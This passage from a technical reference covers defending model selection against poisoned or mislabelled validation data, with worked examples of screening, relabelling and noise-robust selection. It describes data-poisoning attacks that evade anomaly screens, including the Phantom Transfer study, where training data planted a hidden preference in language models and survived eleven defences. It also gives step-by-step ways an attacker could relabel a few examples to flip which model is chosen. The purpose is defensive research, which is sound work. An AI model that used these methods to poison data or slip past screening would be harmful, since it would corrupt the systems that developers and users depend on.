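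Han and colleagues tested SAGE on attacks that leave the labels correct, which people usually miss. Three of the attacks each hid 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 to make a model misclassify one particular image. For each attack, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and reduced the success rate to 5% or less. It also discarded about 270 to 510 clean images, at most about 1% of the clean data. Checking the whole dataset took four minutes, after a one-off 30 minutes to train the network.

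Models trained from scratch on the cleaned data were about five percentage points less accurate than undefended ones. The loss of images probably didn't cause this drop, since another defence reduced accuracy by a similar amount while removing only 205 to 242 images.

SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, lowering their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

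Han and colleagues also ran META-SIFT as a filter, discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. META-SIFT was not designed for filtering, and the few images it ranks highest can be clean even if it misses many of the poisoned ones.

The main difficulty with SAGE is finding the first poisoned examples. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert has to check an average of 200 random images to find two, and must recognise them as poisoned. Han and colleagues expect forensic investigation to supply these examples, and did not test what happens if a poisoned image is mistakenly verified as clean. The method also assumes that the other poisoned images resemble the verified ones. An attacker could make them more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack somewhat. Han and colleagues discuss this but leave testing it to future work.

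SAGE may suit validation data better than META-SIFT because it keeps about 98% of the examples. If it left 20 poisoned examples in a set of 49,000, they could raise the regret by less than 0.1 percentage points. It might also work well against MOSHI, since MOSHI's artificial examples are easy to recognise and an expert could quickly verify two of them. Both points are inferences from the tests on training data.

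### Why a clean subset may be too easy

A search for clean data is most likely to reject difficult examples, which are often the ones that separate good candidate models from bad ones. META-SIFT calculates its weights from the loss, and a blurred or unusual photograph with a correct label can have as high a loss as a poisoned one. Zhang and colleagues' method deliberately selects the most representative examples of each class. They add a separate step to recover difficult clean examples for training, and note that these are hard to tell from poisoned ones.

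Suppose 85% of the clean examples are easy and 15% are hard.

| | Easy examples | Hard examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 99.5% | 60% | 93.6% |
| Candidate B | 99.7% | 50% | 92.2% |

A is better by 1.3 percentage points. On a subset of 500 easy examples, B leads by one correct answer on average, so the choice between them is close to random. With a larger subset of easy examples, B's small lead would become more reliable, and the developer would be more likely to choose the wrong model even though the data is clean.

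No study appears to have measured this effect on model selection, but indirect evidence suggests that the selected examples are unusual. Zeng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse and I-BAU either images selected by META-SIFT or randomly chosen clean images. The selected images led to lower attack success in nine of ten comparisons. They suggest that META-SIFT favours consistent images that are hard to misclassify, which helps in reconstructing a trigger, but they could not confirm this by looking at samples of the selected images.

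Whole classes can be underrepresented too. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a defence that at first put most of the attacked class's clean images in the poisoned set. A model trained on the supposedly clean set did poorly on ordinary images, so the defence needed another step to recover the missing clean images. META-SIFT avoids this by fixing the number of images from each class, but doesn't control for groups within a class, such as photographs taken at night.

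SAGE can make a similar mistake if the verified clean examples don't cover every class. In one comparison, it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when those examples were balanced across classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random.

### Checking the subset for bias

A developer can look for this bias before using a subset to choose a model:

1. Compare the shares of each class, supplier and other known group in the subset with those in the full set.
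2. Compare how often the leading candidates disagree in each. If A and B disagree on 8% of the full set and at most 2% of it is poisoned, they must disagree on at least 6% of the clean examples. If they disagree on only 1% of the subset, it is too easy.
3. Draw a random sample of the rejected examples, have people label them again, and score the candidates on those whose labels they can confirm.
4. Combine the scores in proportion. If the subset is 5% of the data, its score should count for about 5% and the score on the rejected examples for about 95%.

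META-SIFT would contribute little to choosing a model, as the fourth step shows, because nearly all the weight falls on the examples that people have checked. The developer might as well label a random sample of the whole set. A filter like SAGE instead keeps most of the set. If it removes 2% of a 10,000-example validation set, people have only 200 examples to check, and can restore the good ones. They would still miss most of the subtly altered images among the 200. The developer should therefore also compare the candidates with all 200 left out, and treat the choice as unsettled if the winner changes.

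## Screening the validation set for anomalous examples

To screen a validation set, the developer gives every example an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from normal data, and reviews the examples with the highest scores. Unlike SAGE, which finds poison by its resemblance to known poison, screening needs no known poison. It can find crude poison, such as MOSHI's artificial images, with little effort. However, an attacker can design poison with ordinary scores, and valid examples of rare cases often have high scores.

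### The procedure

1. Choose a reference that represents normal data. A trusted set is best. If the attacker could reach only the validation data, as in the MOSHI experiments, the training set will do. Otherwise the only reference is the suspect set itself, and heavy poisoning can then look normal.
2. Score every validation example by how far it departs from the reference.
3. Decide what share of valid examples you can afford to flag by mistake, and set the threshold to match. For 1%, use the score that only 1% of clean examples exceed, measured on examples that played no part in building the score.
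4. Have people review the flagged examples without seeing the candidates' predictions. They correct or remove the bad ones and keep the rest.
5. Run the selection rule with and without the flagged examples. If the winner changes, treat the choice as unsettled until the review is complete.

For the first step, Han and colleagues argue that the purity of the clean reference set is a bigger problem than its size. Size still matters for setting the threshold. With 200 clean examples, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean data depends on the two highest scores, so the true rate of false flags could easily be 2% or 0.5%.

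Without clean examples, the developer can only flag a fixed share of the data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, removed the 5% of each class with the highest scores. This discards 5% of the data even if nothing is wrong with it.

### Anomaly scores

Most scores work on features from a neural network, as SAGE does, because distances between raw pixels say little about content.

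| Score | High when | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | The example is far from the average of its class | Bad examples at an ordinary distance |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | The example is isolated | Bad examples close to one another |
| Loss | A trained model finds the recorded label unlikely | Bad examples that the model has learned to fit |
| Reconstruction error | A network trained on normal inputs cannot reproduce this one | Normal inputs with wrong labels |
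| Distance from the main directions of variation | The features vary in a way that most of the data do not | Bad examples numerous enough to create a direction of their own |
| Spectral signature | The features lie far along the direction in which the class varies most | Bad examples that barely affect that direction |

Koh and colleagues also tested a "slab" score, which measures how far an example is from its class centre, counting only distance along the line between the two class centres. Suppose the first class is centred at (0, 0) and the second at (10, 0), and two examples of the first class lie at (6, 0) and (0, 6). Both are six units from their centre, but only the one at (6, 0) has a high slab score. It is closer to the other class, so its label is more likely to be wrong.

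*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a check for bad examples that cluster near the centre of another class. The check finds the most common label among an example's nearest neighbours, then among twice as many, and flags the example if the two labels differ. If most of an image's ten nearest neighbours are labelled "dog" but most of its twenty nearest are labelled "cat", the image may belong to a small group of cats mislabelled as dogs.

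The features and loss used for screening should not come from a candidate model. Suppose candidate A gets 920 of 1,000 examples right, and the developer removes the 50 on which A has the highest loss. If all 50 are A's mistakes, its accuracy rises from 92% to 96.8%. The other candidates gain less unless they made the same mistakes, so the screen favours A.

A two-sample test checks the validation set as a whole. The developer mixes equal numbers of trusted and suspect examples, trains a classifier on half of the mixture to tell them apart, and tests it on the other half. Accuracy well above 50% means the two sets differ. The classifier needs the labels as well as the inputs to detect relabelling.

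This test is weak at low poisoning rates. If 1% of the suspect examples are bad and the rest match the trusted ones, even a perfect classifier has an expected accuracy of only 50.5%. On 1,000 test examples, that is five more correct answers than expected from guessing, and chance alone typically shifts a guesser's total by about 16. At 10%, the lowest rate in the MOSHI experiments, the classifier could get 50 more right than expected from guessing, which is unlikely to be luck. A harmless difference, such as a new camera, can produce the same result, so the developer still has to look at the examples that the classifier finds easiest to recognise.

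### False removals and rare cases

Suppose 100 of 10,000 validation examples are poisoned, and a screen flags 90% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the valid ones. It flags 90 poisoned examples and 495 valid ones, so about 85% of the flagged examples are valid. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of poisoned examples.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoned, flagged | Valid, flagged | Poisoned share of flagged |
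|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

With 100 poisoned examples, removing everything flagged would cut the poisoning rate from 1% to about 0.1%. But the removal could do more harm than the poison. An attacker who replaced 100 examples could narrow the gap between two candidates by at most 200 correct answers, while removing 495 valid examples could narrow it by as many as 495.

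That worst case would be very unlikely if the screen removed valid examples at random, but it mostly removes unusual ones. Suppose the task is speech recognition, and 300 of the 9,900 valid recordings are of speakers with an uncommon accent. The screen flags 180 of these and 315 of the other 9,600. The table shows the number of correct answers on valid recordings, assuming the flagged recordings in each group are no harder than the rest.

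| | Common accents | Uncommon accent | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 94.0% | 80% | 9,264 | 8,824 |
| Candidate B | 94.5% | 60% | 9,252 | 8,846 |

A leads by 12 before the screening, but B leads by 22 after it, even though B makes twice as many mistakes on the uncommon accent. The developer can check for this problem by comparing the share of recordings flagged in each known group. The screening flags 60% of recordings with the uncommon accent and about 3% of the others, so people should review the 180 flagged recordings with that accent before anyone removes them. Reviewing all 585 flagged recordings takes about 29 hours at three minutes each, the same time per example as for the trusted set.

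### MagNet as a defence against MOSHI

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, designed a detector for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a deployed classifier give a wrong answer. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoder only on normal examples, so it should rebuild similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the size of the difference:

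Reconstruction error = ‖input − rebuilt input‖

This score is less effective when the alteration is small, so MagNet has a second detector that compares the classifier's predicted probabilities for the original and rebuilt inputs. A large change suggests tampering even if the two images look alike. If an input passes the detectors, MagNet gives the classifier the rebuilt version. For model selection, the developer should use only the detectors, because scoring candidates on rebuilt inputs would measure their accuracy on data that differs from what they will face.

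Against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet kept accuracy above 99% for nine of ten attacks on MNIST.

*Moshi Moshi?* suggests MagNet as a possible countermeasure, but nobody appears to have tested it, or any other detector, on MOSHI's examples. MagNet would probably work against the published attack, because the artificial images are crude and the untouched training set would provide thousands of clean examples for training its autoencoder.

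Poisoned examples that look more like real data might pass the screening, but they might also mislead model selection less. MOSHI's generator has to make examples that both resemble real data and mislead the selection, and these two aims worked against each other when it was trained on MNIST.

MagNet cannot detect an attack that only changes labels. It does not use the recorded label, so a relabelled photograph gets exactly the same score as before. In the earlier example, where relabelling 11 of 1,000 images was enough to change which model was chosen, MagNet would give no warning.

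MagNet also failed against attackers who knew how it worked. Meng and Chen found that an attacker with the autoencoder's parameters could defeat it completely. They proposed training several different autoencoders and picking one at random, which they reported raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 80%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, then attacked MagNet without knowing the parameters. They trained their own copies of the defence and made inputs that fooled the copies. These inputs also fooled the original 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10, with changes only 37% to 50% larger than those needed against an undefended classifier. Keeping a detector's parameters secret is therefore not enough if an attacker can build a similar one.

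### Poison that passed several screens

Koh and colleagues tested whether an attacker who plans for screening can still damage a model through its training data. They tested five anomaly scores separately: distance to the class centre, slab, loss, distance from the main directions of variation, and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed the most anomalous 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The table gives the error under whichever score worked best.

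| Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection (Enron emails) | 3% | 24% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs or fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s or 7s | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

Older attacks, which were designed without screening in mind, all failed against these defences. The new attacks succeeded partly because their poisoned examples were close together, so each had near neighbours and looked normal. The result for 1s and 7s agrees with a 2017 proof by Steinhardt and colleagues that the class-centre and slab scores together protect that task at low poisoning rates. Screening can therefore work well when the classes are clearly separate.

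The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against every score except loss. Screening by loss greatly reduced the damage in that case. This suggests keeping the model used to compute the losses secret, though nobody has tested that for model selection.

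Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested newer defences on language models in *Phantom Transfer*. They made training sets that looked like ordinary short answers to everyday requests, but models trained on them came to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, although one of these was a control that removed 10% of examples at random.

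One defence, a language model given the attack's method and target, flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A version without this information flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned example in a standard attack that used an odd trigger word. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the chosen subject as its favourite after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

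| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Informed language model | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Spectral signatures did no better than random removal. The classifier, trained on poisoned examples of all four subjects, stopped only one of the four attacks.

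Applying either result to validation data is an inference, because the poison in both studies worked by changing what a model learned, whereas validation examples only affect the comparison between models. The possible damage is also smaller. Replacing 3% of a validation set can cause a regret of at most 6 percentage points under 0-1 loss, while 3% poison in the spam detector's training data raised its error by 21 points. The main tests in *Phantom Transfer* also used entirely poisoned datasets, which makes it hard for a filter to find a suspicious minority.

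Evading a screen may be easier in one respect with validation data than with training data. The attacker doesn't have to influence training and needs only examples on which the candidate models differ, some of which may be ordinary.

### Testing a screen against an informed attacker

A screen that catches known attacks may fail against poison designed to pass it. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing a defence with attacks aimed at that defence, using a copy of it if the attacker wouldn't know its parameters. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that assuming an attacker with complete knowledge is not always realistic, but helps evaluate defences by revealing the worst case.

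For relabelling, the developer can run a simple version of this test on a copy of the trusted set. They choose a candidate an attacker might promote and find the examples that the leader gets right and this candidate gets wrong. They change those labels to the weaker candidate's answers, run the screen, and count how many changes it misses. Suppose they relabel 50 examples, the screen misses 35, and an attacker would need 11 to reverse the choice. The attacker could use 11 of those 35, so the screen gives no protection against this attack, even though it caught 30% of the changes. A better result wouldn't prove the screen is safe, because an attacker could also alter the inputs.

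### Checking the examples that decide the choice

Under 0-1 loss, an example affects the gap between two candidates only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Inserted or altered examples can look completely normal, but they can't help one candidate overtake another unless the two differ on them. The developer can therefore look for poison by its effect:

1. For each example, subtract the leader's loss from that of a close rival.
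2. Under 0-1 loss, list every example where the difference isn't zero. Under log loss, sort the examples by the size of the difference and start with the largest.
3. Ask people to label the listed examples again, without seeing the recorded labels or knowing which candidate each example favours.
4. Correct or remove the bad examples and recount. Repeat with any other close rivals.

Suppose that on 1,000 clean examples, only model A is right on 50 and only model B is right on 30, so A leads by 20. An attacker changes the labels on 11 of those 50 examples to B's answers. Now only A appears right on 39 and only B on 41, so B leads by two. Reviewers relabel just the 80 examples where exactly one model appears right, which takes four hours instead of the 50 needed for all 1,000. Each correction moves the gap by two, so finding any two of the 11 false labels puts A back in front.

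The reviewers must check all 80 examples, not just the 41 that favour B. Ordinary labelling mistakes help both candidates, so correcting only those that help the leader would give its rival an unfair advantage.

This check should put MOSHI's images near the top of the list, because the candidates' losses on them differ so much. But no published work has tested it against an attack, and it has three weaknesses. Reviewers may not notice subtle changes to correctly labelled images. They also can't review examples that the attacker has deleted, though a signed copy of the original set would reveal the deletion. And a supplier could send only genuine, correctly labelled examples that happen to suit B. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with these, so the developer has to prevent this by controlling how examples are selected.

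## Choosing models with randomly mislabelled validation data

Random labelling mistakes don't always justify the time it takes to screen and relabel data. In the simplest case, symmetric label noise, every example is equally likely to be mislabelled and every wrong class is equally likely to appear. This lowers the measured accuracy of every candidate, but the best candidate still has the highest expected score. This ranking is less reliable when mistakes are more common in some classes or on some kinds of example, and nothing protects it when an attacker chooses the mistakes.

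### Why symmetric noise preserves the order

Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class validation set are wrong. A model that is right on 90% of the examples is marked correct on only 80% of those, but also on 20% of its mistakes, where the wrong label matches the wrong prediction. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. A model that is right on 85% scores 71%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.

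Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general formula for *c* classes when a share *η* of the labels is wrong:

Noisy error rate = *η* + (1 − *cη*/(*c* − 1)) × clean error rate

The term in brackets is the same for every candidate, so their ranking stays the same as long as that term is positive. This requires fewer than 50% of the labels to be wrong with two classes, and fewer than 90% with ten. The table shows how much of a 5-point gap remains.

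| Wrong labels | Gap with two classes | Gap with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The formula fits a measurement in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021), which gave symmetric wrong labels to 40% of a set of photographs in ten classes. A classifier with 73.32% accuracy on the clean labels scored 45.19% on the noisy ones, and the formula predicts 45.18%.

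A smaller gap takes more examples to detect. Suppose that in the two-class case the better candidate alone is right on 8% of examples and the other alone is right on 3%. With clean labels, the better candidate's expected lead reaches twice its standard deviation at about 170 examples. With 20% wrong labels this takes about 485 examples, and with 40% about 4,400.

A large noisy set can still beat a small clean one. The earlier calculation gave a regret limit of 4.2 percentage points for 180 candidates and 10,000 clean examples. With two classes and 20% wrong labels, the limit rises to 4.2/0.6, or 7.0 points. The limit for a trusted set of 1,000 examples is 13.3 points, so the larger set has the better guarantee as long as fewer than about 34% of its labels are wrong.

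All this applies to accuracy, not to log loss, under which even random wrong labels can favour less confident candidates.

### Mistakes that are more common in some classes

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a result that allows different error rates for different classes. It has two conditions:

1. The chance of each wrong label depends only on the example's true class, and not on anything else about the example.
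2. In every class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong label.

If a perfect classifier exists, it also has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels. As a classifier's accuracy on those labels approaches this maximum, its accuracy on clean labels must approach 100%.

The theorem does not cover the ranking of two imperfect candidates. Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and labellers mark 40% of class 1 as class 0 but make no mistakes on class 0.

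| | Right on class 0 | Right on class 1 | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Candidate A | 80% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Candidate B | 100% | 76% | 88% | 77.6% |
| Always predicts class 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% |

Both conditions hold and the perfect classifier comes first, but B beats A, the better classifier, by 7.6 points. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts class 0 ties with A. A mistake on class 0 lowers a candidate's score by one correct answer. A mistake on class 1 lowers it by only a fifth as much on average, because the candidate loses credit when the label is right (60% of the time) and gains credit when the label is wrong (40%). Selection on the noisy labels therefore favours candidates that make their mistakes on class 1.

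Chen and colleagues also limit how bad a classifier can be, given its noisy accuracy:

Clean error rate ≤ (highest possible noisy accuracy − its noisy accuracy) ÷ *m*

Here *m* is the smallest difference across all classes between the share of correct labels and the share of any one wrong label. In the example, *m* is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. B falls 2.4 points short of the maximum, so its error rate is at most 12%, which matches its actual error rate. A falls 10 points short, so its error rate is at most 50%.

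They describe validation as reliable even with few noisy examples. With 1,000, there is at most a 1% chance that a classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy on noisy labels by more than 4.8 points. However, converting this margin to clean accuracy means dividing it by *m*, which turns 4.8 points into 24 in the example.

A developer who knows how often each class gets each wrong label can correct the scores. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, describes a correction based on work by Natarajan and colleagues from 2013. In the example, it would score predictions like this:

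| Recorded label | Score for predicting 0 | Score for predicting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

With the correction, the average scores are 90% for A and 88% for B, the same as their clean accuracies. The correction doesn't affect the ranking under symmetric noise, because it changes every score in the same way. It also makes the scores vary more, so the developer needs more examples. A single altered label can now move the gap between two candidates by 3.3 correct answers instead of 2, which helps an attacker.

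### Mistakes that depend on the example

Real labellers make more mistakes on blurred or ambiguous examples. This breaks the first condition of the theorem, and Bernhardt and colleagues found a case where such errors reversed the ranking of two classifiers. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 and corrupted 40% of both the training and validation labels, with errors that depended on the image. In every class, the correct label was still the most common.

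One classifier was trained with co-teaching, in which each of two networks selects the examples the other learns from, choosing those whose labels are probably correct. The other classifier first learned from unlabelled images, and the researchers deliberately gave it less protection against overfitting.

| | Co-teaching | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean labels | 69.9% | 65.8% |
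| Accuracy on noisy labels | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| Expected with symmetric noise | 43.3% | 41.0% |

A developer using the noisy labels would have chosen the self-supervised classifier and lost about four points. The last row, calculated from the formula above, suggests why. Both classifiers scored higher than they would have under symmetric noise, by 5.5 points for the self-supervised one and 2.6 for the other, so they must have matched more of the wrong labels. Because the training labels had the same kinds of errors, a classifier could learn to repeat them and score higher on the noisy labels.

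The benchmark study of 34 image models mentioned at the start of this reference found a similar effect with real labelling errors, though only on the mislabelled images. Noise is more dangerous when the candidates can learn it, and a developer who buys training and validation labels from the same source should expect this kind of noise.

### Early stopping and tuning on noisy labels

Most experiments with noisy validation labels concern early stopping. Toner and Storkey decide when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a held-out part of the noisy dataset, and report near-optimal results on standard image datasets with six loss functions. The method also worked under several kinds of uneven noise, even though their theory had suggested it wouldn't.

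Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested the same idea on medical images. One of their datasets, PathMNIST, has 107,180 tissue images in nine classes, about 10,000 of them for validation. The table shows test accuracy for ordinary training. The "best" column is a benchmark that no developer could reach in practice, because it comes from choosing the version with the highest test accuracy.

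| Wrong labels | Best version | Chosen on noisy labels | Average of last versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, symmetric | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| 50%, symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| 50%, dependent on the image | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |

Choosing a model version using noisy validation labels was far better than training to the end. The results were less consistent for the ten specialised training methods in the study. When half the labels had errors that depended on the image, the chosen version was on average 3.7 points worse than the best version of the same method, across all eleven methods, and 10.7 points worse for one of them. At 90% noise, training failed, and even the best versions were right on less than a third of the images.

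Early stopping is also an easy kind of selection. A network's accuracy can change by 40 points once it starts to memorise wrong labels, and only severe noise would hide a difference that large. Finished candidates often differ by one or two points, so these results provide little evidence about choosing between them.

*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. It studies how to choose hyperparameters when all the validation labels come from crowd workers, and compares 13 training methods on 35 datasets with real crowd labels. Some of its selection rules combine the workers' answers for each example, then measure the model's error against the combined label. Others measure how well the model predicts each worker's answer, including that worker's typical mistakes. Herde and colleagues conclude that such rules choose hyperparameters effectively.

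Combining several workers' answers reduces the noise before selection, as it does when building a trusted set. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time on a two-class task and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. A 5-point gap between candidates then shrinks to 4.0 points, compared with 3.0 using one worker's labels. The Dawid–Skene algorithm estimates how often each worker confuses each pair of classes and gives reliable workers more influence.

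Herde and colleagues also cite less encouraging work. Kuo and colleagues found in 2023 that even small amounts of noise in validation scores, from wrong labels or other causes, can make tuning much worse. Inouye and colleagues found in 2017 that ordinary validation can mislead when the wrong labels are concentrated in one part of the data. To correct for this, they added similar label errors to the training data and left the validation labels alone, so that candidates that learn the errors are penalised.

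### Errors that an attacker chooses

These results give no assurance against an attacker. Random mistakes preserve the candidates' ranking because they affect both candidates' correct answers at the same rate, but an attacker can place every mistake where it lowers the better candidate's score.

Suppose candidate A gets 900 of 1,000 two-class examples right and candidate B gets 850. If 200 labels chosen at random are wrong, A still leads by 30 on average. If an attacker instead relabels just 26 examples that only A gets right, B leads by two. Random mistakes also make the attack easier, because once they have cut A's lead to 30, the attacker needs to relabel only 16 such examples to put B ahead.

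Measuring the noise wouldn't reveal the attack, because an error rate of 2.6% looks harmless and is lower than in many public benchmarks. The correction for class error rates doesn't help either, since it assumes that every example of a class had the same chance of a wrong label. The set of 10,000 examples could have up to 34% random wrong labels and still keep its advantage over a trusted set, but it would lose that advantage if an attacker replaced about 4.6% of the examples.

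### Choosing without validation labels

If wrong labels are the problem, a developer can try to select without any. Nikolaou proposes a method that needs only inputs, such as photographs nobody has labelled. It compares training settings by how stable their predictions are and how far they depart from those of the other candidates:

1. Train two copies of each candidate on separate halves of the training data.
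2. Have all the copies predict the class of each unlabelled input, and note each candidate's usual prediction.
3. Let the candidates vote on each input. The most common prediction is the consensus.
4. For each candidate, calculate *D*, the share of inputs where its usual prediction differs from the consensus, and *π*, how often a copy departs from the candidate's usual prediction.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest score, where *c* is the number of classes:

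Score = *D* + *π* × (1 − *cD*/(*c* − 1))

If the consensus were always right, the score would estimate the candidate's error rate. With two classes, a candidate with a *D* of 4% and a *π* of 6% scores 9.5%. A second candidate is more stable but further from the consensus, with a *D* of 10% and a *π* of 1%. It scores 10.8%, so the method selects the first.

The halves must be separate so that the copies learn from different wrong labels. Copies that share most of their training data, as in 5-fold cross-validation, repeat the same errors and look more stable than they are.

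In the most favourable result for the consensus method, from tests on five datasets with 19 candidates, its average regret was 0.85 percentage points, compared with 2.19 for hold-out validation on noisy labels. This comparison favours the consensus method because Nikolaou trained each candidate 12 times on different random samples with fresh label noise, which a developer with one dataset can't do. Half of the hold-out results also used only 40 validation examples. With the full validation sets of 113 to 359 examples, the average regret was 0.69 points for the consensus method and 1.13 for hold-out validation.

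A second test gave each method a single noisy dataset. It covered 15 datasets, three kinds of noise and five random repetitions, again with 19 candidates. The table shows the average regret in percentage points.

| Selection method | All noise | Noise that depends on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.86 | 13.01 |
| Hold-out, noisy labels | 3.26 | 5.95 |
| Consensus, no validation labels | 2.20 | 3.44 |
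| 5-fold cross-validation, noisy labels | 1.96 | 3.95 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, corrected for noise | 1.49 | 2.82 |

The consensus method beat hold-out validation with only about 1.2 times the computation. Corrected cross-validation did better still but needed nearly five times as much computation as hold-out. Nikolaou recommends it for a developer with one dataset and a varied set of candidates. The datasets had at most a few thousand examples and the networks were small, so the results may not carry over to large models.

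The method fails when many candidates make the same mistake, because the consensus is then wrong and candidates score higher for agreeing with it. In a simulation, the regret was 0.29 points when at most a quarter of the candidates came from a family with a shared flaw, and 4.9 points when half did. Giving each group of near-identical candidates a single vote reduced the 4.9 points to 0.93.

Uneven label noise can bias all the candidates the same way. If many training examples of one class carry the other class's label, every candidate learns to predict the second class too often. Because the candidates agree, the method doesn't detect the error. As Nikolaou mislabelled a growing share of one class, the method's regret rose from 0.29 to 7.0 points. Hold-out validation on noisy labels worked well until the share reached 40%, when its regret was 5.1 points. With the correction and the true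 error rates, its regret stayed below 0.8 points.

Because the method uses no validation labels, an attacker cannot influence it by relabelling validation examples. Other attacks remain possible, and Nikolaou did not test any. The method assumes that the unlabelled inputs resemble those the model will be used on, so an attacker could add artificial inputs on which a good candidate differs from the consensus. A dishonest provider could fill the candidate list with models that share a flaw. The training labels still affect every copy, so poisoned training data can distort the vote. The method also requires retraining every candidate, so a client who receives only finished models cannot use it.

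*NADS* (Zhang, Wu and Du, 2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, normally picks a version of the model by its loss on 1,000 held-out examples. For early stopping when those labels are scarce or noisy, the paper suggests looking for signs of overfitting in the network's weights instead.

### Relabelling the disputed examples

The repair that takes the least work is usually to relabel the examples on which the leading candidates disagree. Under 0-1 loss, an example where two candidates make the same prediction can't affect the difference in their loss, whatever its true label. Relabelling every example where their predictions differ therefore gives the same difference as relabelling the whole set.

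The two candidates with clean accuracies of 90% and 85% disagree on 110 of the 1,000 examples. Relabelling a random sample of these may be enough to choose between them. If people relabel 40, the better candidate leads by about 18 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6. On all 1,000 original labels, a fifth of which are wrong, it leads by 30 with a standard deviation of 10.4, so the 40 verified labels are slightly more reliable.

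With more than two classes, the list must include examples whose recorded label matches neither prediction. Suppose A predicts "cat", B predicts "dog" and the recorded label is "lorry". Both candidates appear wrong, but if the photograph shows a cat, correcting the label gives A another correct answer. An attacker could therefore relabel examples that only A gets right with a class that neither candidate predicted. Each change narrows A's lead by one correct answer, and a review limited to examples where exactly one candidate appears right would miss it.

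When there are many close candidates, the list of disagreements may be too long to review. Bernhardt and colleagues offer a way to decide which labels to check first. They train a separate model and score each example by

Priority = loss on the recorded label − uncertainty of the prediction

An example has high priority for relabelling if the model confidently predicts something other than the recorded label. Ambiguous examples have lower priority because several people may have to look at them before a majority agrees. In simulations with photographs and chest X-rays, random checking needed 2.5 to 3 times as many new labels as this approach to make 90% of the labels correct.

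They also used it on the two classifiers whose order the noise had reversed. After they relabelled 10% of the 50,000 validation images, the better classifier was ahead again, but only by 0.07 points, which is within the variation between runs. After 20%, it led by 0.6 points. Their procedure also looked for wrong labels on images where both classifiers made the same prediction. They could have avoided that work by checking only the images where the classifiers disagreed.

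As with screening, the model that sets the priorities should not be one of the candidates. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend training it only on the data under review, so that it doesn't carry over errors from the training set. It can still miss errors that follow a consistent pattern, because it may learn the pattern and treat those labels as correct. The list of disagreements also misses errors that both candidates have learned, but those errors can't affect the choice between them.

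## Replacing the average loss with a robust score

Relabelling only works when a person can tell what the right label is, so it doesn't help with old measurements that nobody can take again, such as last year's river level. The developer can instead keep every example and change how the losses are combined, so that a few extreme losses no longer decide the result. This matters mainly for squared error and log loss, which have no upper limit.

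### Why a robust model can lose on squared error

Many training methods resist outliers, but a model trained this way can still be rejected at validation. Suppose a validation set holds 95 sound readings of 10 and five faulty readings of 110. A robustly trained candidate predicts 10, while an ordinary one trained on data with the same faults predicts 15, the mean of all 100 readings.

| | Robust candidate | Ordinary candidate |
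|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, sound readings | 0 | 25 |
| Mean squared error, all readings | 500 | 475 |
| Mean absolute error, all readings | 5 | 9.5 |

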